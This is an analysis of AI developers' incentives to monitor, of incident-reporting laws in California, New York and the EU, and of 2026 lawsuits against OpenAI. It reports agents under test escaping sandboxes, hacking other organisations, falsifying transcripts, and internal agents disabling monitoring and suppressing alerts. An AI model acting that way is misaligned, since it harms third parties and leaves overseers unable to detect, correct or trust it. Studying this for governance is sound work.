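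The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen introduced the idea that liability can deter a firm from looking for wrongdoing in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), and she developed it with Reinier Kraakman in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). They considered firms that are strictly liable for their employees' deliberate wrongs, which means that the firm pays even if it did its best to prevent them. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish two effects of monitoring in such a firm. Monitoring deters some wrongs, which reduces what the firm can expect to pay, but it also makes the authorities more likely to learn of the wrongs that still happen, which increases that amount.

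In their example, a firm that does not monitor has five wrongdoers, and the authorities catch each one with probability 1/5. If F is the fine for each detected wrong, the firm expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F, or F. With monitoring there are only three wrongdoers, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2, so the firm expects to pay 1.5F plus the cost of monitoring. The firm is therefore better off not monitoring, whatever the size of the fine. A larger fine strengthens the incentive not to monitor, because the extra 0.5F grows with it. In the model with R, by contrast, a large enough sanction always makes monitoring worthwhile, because monitoring there does not change q.

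Monitoring makes detection more likely because it leaves records that the authorities can demand. Arlen and Kraakman mention a securities firm, Princeton Newport, whose documents and recorded phone calls later gave the government evidence of alleged wrongdoing.

The firm can also announce monitoring and then skip it. If the would-be wrongdoers believe the announcement, only three of them act. A firm that monitors then expects to pay 1.5F plus the cost of monitoring, while one that only pretends to monitor expects to pay 0.6F. Employees who work this out will not believe the announcement, so it will not deter them. An AI developer's users are in a similar position, because they can rarely tell whether anyone reads the logs.

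The argument applies imperfectly to AI. A developer polices customers and software, not just employees, and it is unsettled how far it is legally liable for what they do. OpenAI denies that it had any duty to warn anyone about the Tumbler Ridge killer, but the lawsuits depend heavily on OpenAI's system having flagged her account and its staff having read it. If the company had never scanned conversations, the families would have had much less to base their claims on.

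Anthropic's search for intrusions in its tests carried the same risk, since two of the three victims had noticed nothing and might never have found out. Anthropic searched anyway and told them, which shows that the incentive not to look can be overcome. OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier may have helped by making it more likely that someone would ask whether Anthropic had a similar problem.

Arlen and Kraakman distinguish monitoring from preventive measures, which make a wrong harder to commit without making it easier to detect. Strict liability works reasonably well for prevention. A developer that fears what its own records might reveal could spend generously on filters that refuse dangerous requests and very little on investigating the people who make them. The filters would partly protect outsiders, but nobody would follow up on a user who kept trying.

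### Removing the penalty for looking

Arlen and Kraakman's simplest remedy is to make the firm liable only if it fails to monitor, investigate and report properly. Suppose proper monitoring costs M and the fine for each wrong that comes to light is 2M. In their example, a firm that ignores its duty then expects to pay 2M, while one that does its duty pays only M because it is not liable for wrongs that occur despite its monitoring.

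For this to work, a court has to know what proper monitoring is, which is hard when the field has no accepted standard. Arlen and Kraakman think courts need less information than it seems, because a judge only has to ask whether some further measure would have been worth its cost, not design the ideal system. With the Hugging Face attack, which came out of a test, a judge could ask whether OpenAI should have applied its chain-of-thought monitoring to research workloads as well as coding. Even a badly defined duty will produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none. A second weakness is that a firm that meets its duty pays nothing for the remaining harm, so it may take on too many risky activities.

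Another remedy leaves the firm strictly liable but stops prosecutors from using the firm's own findings against it. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that firms would trust such a promise, because officials can't easily forget that an offence took place. Some US states went further and shielded companies' environmental audits from use in any proceedings, which also protected the individual culprits. A similar shield for AI developers could deny victims the chat logs they need to prove their case.

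A court could also reduce the fine as detection improves. In the illustration, a firm whose monitoring raised q from 0.1 to 0.2 would see the sanction fall from $200 million to $100 million. Its expected payment for each missed event would stay at $20 million, so it would no longer be penalized for keeping better records. This helps with routine monitoring, but a firm that has just discovered a particular event is still better off not disclosing it.

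When employees cannot verify a firm's monitoring, Arlen and Kraakman prefer a composite system with at least two levels of sanction. Every firm is fined for the harm, which gives it a reason to prevent harm, but a firm that failed to monitor, investigate or report is fined much more. In their example, the lower fine is 2h, where h is the harm from one wrong, and the higher fine must be at least 3h plus the cost of monitoring.

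The higher fine also has to be large enough that the firm does not expect to save money by hiding a wrong. If the authorities would eventually discover four in five of the wrongs that the firm already knows about, the fine for hiding one must be at least 2.5h. The less likely discovery is, the larger this penalty has to be. In the illustration, where a report costs $5 million and outsiders might discover one hidden event in ten, the penalty for hiding an event would have to be at least $50 million.

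Under an all-or-nothing discount, a company that expects to fail one duty, perhaps because it doubts that its staff will report what they find, may give up on the others as well. Arlen and Kraakman would therefore add intermediate fines that give partial credit. They considered the US Sentencing Guidelines, which already offered companies reduced penalties for compliance work, an inadequate version of this idea.

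### A firm that cares about outsiders

The firm in the model is completely selfish, while real developers employ people who don't want strangers to die. Let a be the weight that the firm gives to harm suffered by outsiders, from 0 for no concern to 1 for full concern. Its choice becomes:

m = N(a·H + q·S − R)/c, again with a minimum of zero

With the weak sanction of $1 million and the reporting cost of $5 million, the selfish firm does no monitoring. Under the same conditions, a firm that gives half weight to outsiders' harm chooses a monitoring level of about 0.13. A firm that gives it full weight chooses about 0.38, almost exactly the level the selfish firm chooses under the $200 million sanction.

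These forces add up, and together they can make a firm monitor too much. A firm with full concern that also faces the $200 million sanction, and pays nothing to report, would try to stop every event. It would spend $200 million to prevent $200 million of harm, which leaves society no better off than with no monitoring. No firm seems close to this problem now, but it is a reason not to set every device at full strength.

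| Quantity | Devices that could change it | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| q, the chance that outsiders discover a missed event | Duties to report incidents, court orders for documents, embedded assessors, employees who speak out | The same devices can raise R, because more outsiders ask about each event |
| S, the sanction after discovery | Higher statutory penalties, damages, professional discipline | A firm cannot pay more than it has, and courts may resist very large sums |
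| R, the cost of reporting what the firm finds | Reduced penalties for firms that report, limits on how others use the reports | A generous limit may keep evidence from victims |
| a, the weight on outsiders' harm | Company missions, professional norms, the non-distribution constraint in a nonprofit | Outsiders cannot observe it directly |
| c, the cost of monitoring | Shared standards and tools | Cheap monitoring may still be poor monitoring |

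A published pledge fits in more than one row because it raises a if managers take it seriously, and raises S if a court or regulator can penalise the company for breaking it. A duty to report can help or hurt monitoring, depending on whether it raises q·S by more than it raises R.

### Growth is easy to measure

The model treats the firm as one person choosing m. In practice many employees decide how to spend their time, and they respond to what the company rewards.

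Employers often pay fixed wages even though theory seems to favour paying for results. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model in which a fixed wage can make sense even when the employer has good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. Most jobs contain several tasks, and the employer can measure some much better than others. If it pays for a measurable task, workers shift time and attention to it from the others.

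An engineer at an AI company might spend a week making the product more attractive to new subscribers or finding out why a monitor missed a threat. On a fixed salary, she has no financial reason to prefer either and can follow her manager's priorities or her own judgement. If the company adds a bonus for subscriber growth, every hour she spends on the monitor costs her money. This gives her a reason to neglect monitoring even if her manager wants her to do both, and a larger bonus strengthens that reason.

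A company can easily measure growth by counting its subscribers every day. The quality of its monitoring is harder to measure because it depends on threats that nobody noticed. Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that certain corporate crimes are more common where firms judge their staff mainly on short-run profits. That evidence comes from other industries and concerns crimes, not weak monitoring, but it is consistent with the idea that a developer focused on growth may monitor too little.

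A company could try to reward monitoring too, but the available measures capture only part of it. Reviewers paid for each flag they close will close flags quickly. OpenAI's rule that staff should hear of concerning activity within 30 minutes sets a useful target for speed, but it would not have corrected the decision to let the ExploitGym test continue after the alert of June 27. Regulators who reward whatever a company can document may likewise get the box-ticking that Chilson and Rinehart warn about.

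It may work better to separate the jobs, giving monitoring staff fixed salaries and managers whose pay does not depend on growth. But the company still answers to investors, who can see revenue far more easily than missed threats. Arlen and Kraakman add that the managers of a publicly traded company bear much of the burden of policing it but do not directly pay its fines. A large S may therefore affect the people who set the monitoring budget less than the formula implies.

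### What the model leaves out

Real monitoring produces false alarms, which deprive innocent users of their accounts and some of their privacy. A full calculation of the social optimum would subtract that harm. The model also fixes N, although a developer can reduce the number of harmful events by making its systems safer or releasing fewer of them. Events differ enormously in severity. The firm in the model knows q and m exactly, but a real developer may have only a vague idea of either.

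Competition is missing as well, and it could push monitoring either way. A developer that skimps on monitoring can charge less than a careful rival or put the savings into growth. Hadfield and Freedman therefore argue that only a government can set a minimum that applies to everyone, which protects responsible developers from being undercut. But developers competing for contracts with banks and hospitals might offer better monitoring to win them. They would have the most reason to improve the parts that protect the customer.

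Reputation would add to S in the formula when customers leave after a scandal, and to R when customers are alarmed by incidents that the company found and reported itself. Arlen and Kraakman regard market penalties as essentially a form of strict liability, with the same perverse effect on monitoring. Even if lost business made a company bear the full cost of its failures, they think it would usually still need a separate legal duty to monitor. California says OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control in testing. If a competitor reported only five, its customers could not tell whether its agents were safer or it had looked less hard.

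## Duties to report incidents to public authorities

In most of the incidents of 2026, the developer decided when and how much to tell outsiders. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that limit this choice by requiring developers to report certain serious incidents to a public authority by a deadline. A developer can face a penalty for failing to report.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for the most powerful general-purpose models, which can run chatbots, coding agents and other products.

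### What a developer has to report

SB 53 covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must report four kinds of event, which the law calls critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (its numerical parameters) without permission, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
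- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out the behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

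The Tumbler Ridge case, which involved the public use of ChatGPT, falls well outside these definitions. The killer murdered eight people, and ChatGPT neither escaped anyone's control nor deceived OpenAI. SB 53 also has a 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life, but it applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, so a user who seems to be planning a shooting does not trigger it.

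It is less clear whether the Hugging Face attack, which came out of a test, had to be reported. It caused no known injuries, so only the clause on deception could plausibly apply. The agents falsified some transcripts, and the exception for tests might not have covered this, because ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the deception would also have had to show a higher risk of catastrophe. California said that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

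New York first planned to tie its reporting duty to incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage. The final version uses California's definition instead, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes. It also has the same exception for tests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

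The EU sets a much lower threshold for harm. A single death or case of serious harm to a person's health is enough, even if the AI system caused it only indirectly. The definition also includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. But Sidhu and colleagues note that it mostly requires harm that has already happened. In a case like Tumbler Ridge, a European authority might receive a report after the shooting, but would be unlikely to receive one when staff closed the account eight months earlier. None of the three laws would have required OpenAI to warn anyone early enough to help.

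If developers had to report every alarming conversation, police would receive the private chats of many people who were venting or writing fiction, and could easily miss the few that mattered. The narrow definitions avoid this problem, but they leave developers to decide whether to report an individual threat.

### When the clock starts

In California, the developer has 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. In New York, it has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough facts to reasonably believe that one has, according to the statute on the State Senate's website. Without the second starting point, a company could delay its report by taking a long time to reach a conclusion. For high-risk systems, the EU allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

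The run-up to the Hugging Face attack shows how much the wording could matter. On July 5, OpenAI's responders discovered that agents under test had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. If this had legally been a reportable incident, and the responders already knew enough to believe so, New York's deadline would have been July 8, three days before agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers. California's would have been July 20, a week after the attack ended. Even a report on July 8 might not have prevented anything, since an official would have had to understand it and act on it within three days.

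### What the authority learns and can do

Under California's SB 53, incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also handles wildfires and earthquakes. Developers and members of the public can file them confidentially through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A company could probably fit its answers on one page. Cal OES must review developers' reports and can pass them to other agencies, but SB 53 gives it no express power to demand logs or question staff.

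A large frontier developer, one whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also send the office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule. New York has the same requirement, but the regulator must agree to any different schedule, according to a restatement of the act by IRMI, an insurance education publisher.

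New York is creating a dedicated office, funded by fees on developers, within its Department of Financial Services. The office can make rules, assess those fees and publish an annual report, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. PolicyRisk's summary of the law adds that the office may require follow-up reports after an incident. If so, it could ask for the explanation and evidence that California's short form leaves out.

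Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use stronger powers over general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can use these powers even if the provider has not reported an incident.

The public sees very little of these incident reports. California exempts them from its public records law. The legislature's reason was that they could contain information that threatens public safety or compromises the response to an incident, which is a fair concern while a security flaw is still open. Officials will instead publish anonymised totals once a year. New York's act also exempts incident reports from public disclosure. Its sponsor says that it expands access to them, so the extra access seems to be for other government bodies.

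| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most powerful general-purpose models | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system | August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Duty | Monitor after release (Article 72); report serious incidents (Article 73) | Track, document and report serious incidents (Article 55) | Report critical safety incidents | Same as California |
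| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Public output | No routine publication of individual reports | No routine publication of individual reports | Anonymised annual report from January 2027 | Anonymised annual report from January 2028 |
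| Maximum penalty | For most provider breaches, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Internal deployment | Yes, if the company puts a high-risk system into service for itself | Uncertain for models it has not released | Yes | Yes |
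| Models under test | Generally only tests in real-world conditions | Uncertain before release | Yes, with an exception for deception that the test was designed to elicit | Same as California |

In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the start of the EU's high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Laws in California and New York cover more of what happens inside a company than EU law does, because their definitions of an incident do not require that anyone outside the developer has used the model. The EU's duties for general-purpose models depend largely on the provider placing the model on the European market. Those duties would be easier to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, than to the unreleased research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

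### The penalties against revenue

California's SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but only large frontier developers can face a penalty under the law. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

$1 million is very little for the companies in these cases. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at nearly $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). Reuters, citing a single source, put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). Both figures are unaudited and project recent sales over a full year.

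| Maximum penalty | OpenAI, at $70 billion a year | Anthropic, at $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; first violation in New York) | $1 million ÷ $70 billion = 0.0014%, or about 7.5 minutes of revenue | $1 million ÷ $65 billion = 0.0015%, or about 8 minutes |
| $3 million (later violations in New York) | $3 million ÷ $70 billion = 0.0043%, or about 23 minutes | $3 million ÷ $65 billion = 0.0046%, or about 24 minutes |
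| 3% of turnover (EU) | 3% × $70 billion = $2.1 billion, or about 11 days | 3% × $65 billion = $1.95 billion, or about 11 days |

The EU row overstates the fine the Commission could impose this year, because the law bases the maximum on turnover from the previous financial year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was a little over $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer. Three percent of that is about $600 million, which is still about 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

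Each unreported incident could be a separate violation under California's law, so penalties can add up. But the penalties for 80 violations would total at most $80 million, or 0.11% of $70 billion, and most of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI reportedly admitted probably don't meet the law's definition.

The state maximums are also far below $50 million, the penalty needed to stop a purely selfish company from hiding an event in the monitoring model's invented example. Real companies have other reasons to report, including the risk that a cover-up makes a later lawsuit much worse. But the state penalties alone seem unlikely to persuade a company to report if it would rather stay silent.

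### Incident databases and a study of compliance

The official reports are confidential, so researchers checking whether developers comply have to use public records. The AI Incident Database collects alleged harms and near misses, partly from public submissions. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that searches reputable news media. The AIAAIC Repository accepts public submissions and includes events that might have caused harm. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the databases use different definitions, so their totals are not comparable. The AI Incident Database also hosts several schemes for classifying the causes and effects of incidents, but nobody has applied any of them to all of its records.

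In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used this database to look for signs that companies were following the EU AI Act, European data protection law and NIST's voluntary guidance on AI risk. They began with 1,365 records and selected incidents from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to governance after deployment. They excluded deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams, copyright disputes and some other cases, which left 480 incidents.

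Software coded the incidents. For the EU's monitoring duty (Article 72), it combined how each incident came to light with a search for words about monitoring. For the reporting duty (Article 73), it combined a marker of severity with evidence in the text that someone had made a report. The researchers found no evidence of the required monitoring in 77.1% of the incidents, or about 370. They found no evidence of reporting in 82.9% of the incidents to which they thought Article 73 applied.

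These figures reflect the public record more than compliance. A journalist covering a faulty hiring tool has little reason to mention its maker's monitoring, and may not know about it. Confidential reports do not appear in the news either, so a company that told the authorities everything could still appear to have reported nothing. For the EU rules, the study calls missing evidence "non-compliance", even though the duties in Articles 72 and 73 did not yet apply to the companies in these cases. Mumtaz and colleagues do not list this among the study's limitations. The study also did not cover SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and it excluded deliberate misuse, which ruled out cases like Tumbler Ridge.

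One of the study's results supports monitoring less strongly than it first appears to. When a company had detected an incident itself, 87.5% of cases showed full or partial compliance with the EU monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% when outsiders had detected it. But the first group contained only 24 incidents, and the database probably misses many problems that companies find and fix quietly. The comparison is also partly circular, because the software used the method of detection to decide whether a company was monitoring. The study makes a reasonable case that outsiders bring most publicly known incidents to light, since they detected the other 456, but that share also depends on which incidents reach a public database.

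### A duty to report what the company knows

A developer can report only the incidents it has noticed. An intrusion recorded in Anthropic's test transcripts went unnoticed from April to July. If it had been a reportable incident, California's 15-day reporting period would have started only in July. New York's broader wording would probably not have started the period earlier, because a company has not learned the facts in a log that nobody has read. A law that punishes late reports but not poor detection therefore gives a company a reason to look for incidents less carefully.

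One solution is a separate duty to monitor. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to add one to SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that it would require developers to watch frontier models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would fill a gap in SB 53. The closest the law now comes to a monitoring duty is requiring large developers to write and follow a safety framework, and each developer decides most of what it commits to in that framework.

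A monitoring duty would probably have helped in Anthropic's case, where staff only had to look to notice the problem. It might have helped Hugging Face less, because OpenAI's staff let the test continue after an alert. California alleges that something similar happened on September 20, when an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. To be useful, the duty would also have to cover how developers respond to alerts. Regulators would also need a way to judge whether monitoring is good enough, which the field does not yet have.

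Users and victims can report what the company's own tools miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Victims do not always know about an incident, however. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems, but most of the organisations that Claude models broke into did not notice theirs, and the people of Tumbler Ridge could not have known about a stranger's chats. California's portal accepts reports from the public, but the law only lets officials review these, while it requires them to review reports from developers.

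Employees often know more about an incident than its victims do, and SB 53 protects some employees who report certain dangers or violations. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this protection does not extend to outside evaluators. An investigator invited by a developer is therefore less protected than the developer's own safety staff.

Inspection is probably the strongest of these remedies, because an official who can read the logs does not have to wait for the company to notice an incident. California's recent experience suggests that questioning the company also helps. According to IBTimes UK's account of the state's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by the time the state sued, but it told investigators about more than 80. The state says OpenAI still withheld many of the details.

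Regular inspections would need a lot of skilled staff. Even the METR and Redwood investigators, who focused on about a week of agent activity, needed AI agents to do much of the reading. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their risks while giving the government ways to check their claims. So far the state seems to have relied more on trust than on checking. The report concludes that California needs to improve its ability to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

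### Enforcement so far

California's main legal response to the Hugging Face attack has come from outside its reporting system. The attorney general announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on November 16, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither of these general legal grounds requires a critical safety incident, so the state can use them even though it considered the attack too minor for a mandatory report.

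Elsewhere, regulators have had little time for enforcement. The European Commission has had powers over general-purpose models for only a few months, the EU's high-risk duties are more than a year away, and New York's law has yet to take effect. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report should give the public an official count of the incidents the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, without naming the companies.

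## Investigations, lawsuits and parliamentary hearings

A company that files an incident report chooses most of what goes into it. But after something has gone wrong, the law lets investigators demand documents, question people under oath and ask a judge to order changes. The main example so far is the suit California filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had served the company with a subpoena (a legal order to produce evidence) on September 30.

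### What an investigator can demand

An earlier Alabama subpoena over the same attack, which came out of a test, shows how much a state can ask for. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered OpenAI to appear with documents and answers, and defined the company to include its foundation, subsidiaries, employees and board members. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, the state asked for anything relating to the use of ExploitGym on any OpenAI model, and for the names of staff who had raised safety concerns. It also defined the attack by OpenAI's blog post as it stood on August 6, presumably so that later edits could not change the request.

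Investigators could use the names to find people who objected while the test was still running. But employees who know a state may ask for their names might hesitate to put a concern in writing.

A company can object to a subpoena or answer only part of it, and the official who issued it then usually needs a judge to enforce it. A lawsuit adds discovery, in which each side can demand the other's records and question its witnesses under oath. A witness who lies commits perjury, and the judge can penalise a party that refuses to cooperate. When Canada's AI minister met OpenAI's safety team about Tumbler Ridge, he could not compel the company to produce records or testify under oath.

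In the Hugging Face case, the most useful evidence would cover the two weeks before the attack, when staff saw warning signs but did not end the test. The public has only OpenAI's account of that period. Internal messages could show what staff knew and whether anyone disagreed, and sworn testimony could establish who had the authority to stop the test. The same evidence could settle whether OpenAI first learned of its loss of control from its own alert or from Hugging Face.

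### California's two legal claims

California sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The state's case centres on models being tested, not on ChatGPT. No court has yet ruled on its allegations about OpenAI's conduct.

The first claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and of allowing agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

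The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about its monitoring. OpenAI allegedly claimed to run its tests under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. If the oversight was not constant and the monitoring was not robust, OpenAI's statements misled people. California also alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, its main safety framework, according to an AI-assisted summary in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

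OpenAI has supplied some of the evidence for this theory by admitting that it had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on coding. But phrases such as "constant oversight" are the state's description of what OpenAI promised, so a lot may depend on the company's exact words and on whether a reasonable reader would have thought they covered tests as well as products. A judge would also find it hard to measure whether monitoring was "robust". Another drawback of the theory is that it is harder to use against a company that promises nothing about monitoring.

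The second claim is public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. It covers outsiders who never bought anything from OpenAI or read its statements. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. The state raises the possibility of attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks, according to Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack*.

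Most of that harm has not happened, which probably makes the claim harder to prove. OpenAI could also argue that testing a model without its safeguards benefits society, because developers learn how dangerous the model is before releasing it. But Bonta's objection is narrower: he accuses OpenAI of running such tests in an environment with known flaws and without proper oversight.

### The 80 losses of control and the disputed subpoenas

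The state says OpenAI itself reported more than 80 losses of control during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest that the others were similar. Some may have been serious, while others may have involved an agent that briefly reached a website it was supposed to avoid. The total also means little without the number of tests OpenAI ran.

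Part of the complaint concerns OpenAI's internal use of agents. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast. This is arguably more worrying for monitoring than another sandbox escape, because if an agent disables monitoring, reviewers have nothing to review and the company has nothing to report.

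California accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would keep sharing information. That reply does not directly address the charge that records are missing. OpenAI may have good reasons for some redactions, such as an unfixed security flaw in another company's software, and a judge could review the disputed pages privately to decide whether the redactions are justified.

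### What the state wants from the court

California wants an order that changes how OpenAI develops and tests its models. It also seeks the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained through unfair practices, the surrender of profits from those practices, and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

The penalties depend heavily on how the court counts violations. If it treated 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. That is about three minutes of revenue at $70 billion a year, and much less than the $80 million maximum for 80 violations of SB 53. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million people who had seen a misleading statement, the maximum would be $5 billion.

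The surrendered profits could exceed the lower figure, but a model under test has no customers, so the state would have to connect the alleged misconduct with money that OpenAI earned elsewhere. A court order might therefore matter more than any payment. It could, for example, require OpenAI to monitor all its tests or to stop a test if nobody answers an alert. But the judge would need a fairly precise standard to write such an order and someone competent to check that OpenAI obeyed it.

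### The state suits over ChatGPT

Other states have sued over ChatGPT, a product in public use. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that these suits also rely on consumer protection law and public nuisance. The states allege a different kind of harm, saying that ChatGPT reinforces users' delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence, including mass shootings.

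These accusations mostly concern how OpenAI designed the chatbot, and only partly how it monitors users. The states say OpenAI took too few steps to keep children off ChatGPT, and cite the cyber incidents as further evidence of poor risk management, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. They also accuse the company of collecting minors' personal information without adequate safeguards. The complaints about children's access and data collection conflict somewhat, because a company usually has to examine more data about its users to work out which of them are children.

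Florida had sued earlier, on June 1. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges, according to the office's summary, that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, ignored repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. The suit grew out of a criminal investigation connected with a shooting at Florida State University, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. British Columbia's suit over Tumbler Ridge concerns monitoring more directly than any of these, because it involves an account that OpenAI had already flagged.

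OpenAI told reporters that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers. It also said it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Platformer, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

The eight states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They have also proposed restricting OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves unless the company can ensure that the models share human values. A judge may be reluctant to order that restriction in a consumer protection case.

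### Inquiries in Washington, Canberra and Ottawa

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the US Senate have also opened inquiries. Both can compel evidence, but the FTC normally keeps what it collects confidential during an investigation, so the public may learn nothing for a long time, even from a productive inquiry. Congress can question witnesses in public. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar nonprofits have testified to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. This testimony was useful, though it came from assessors rather than the companies.

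Australia has held a parliamentary hearing. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, and attributes such incidents to testing and development. A hearing can put a company's explanation on the public record, but Australian legislators would struggle to make a company in San Francisco hand over its logs.

Although the Canadian government's formal position was weak, OpenAI explained its decision and promised changes within days of meeting the AI minister about Tumbler Ridge, though not under oath. By contrast, the privacy commissioner's formal order for documents has led to a court challenge.

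| Proceeding | System concerned | Latest step, as of late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's suit | Mainly models under test, with some internal use | Filed November 16; no ruling |
| Eight states' suits | ChatGPT, in public use | Filed October 14; allegations unproven |
| Florida's suit | ChatGPT, in public use | Filed June 1; allegations unproven |
| Subpoena from 42 states | ChatGPT, in public use | Issued in June; OpenAI says it is cooperating |
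| Alabama's subpoena | Models under test | Issued in August |
| 41 Tumbler Ridge suits, including British Columbia's | ChatGPT, in public use | OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss them; hearing on sealed records due December 17 |
| B.C. privacy commissioner's order | ChatGPT, in public use | OpenAI has asked a court to review it |
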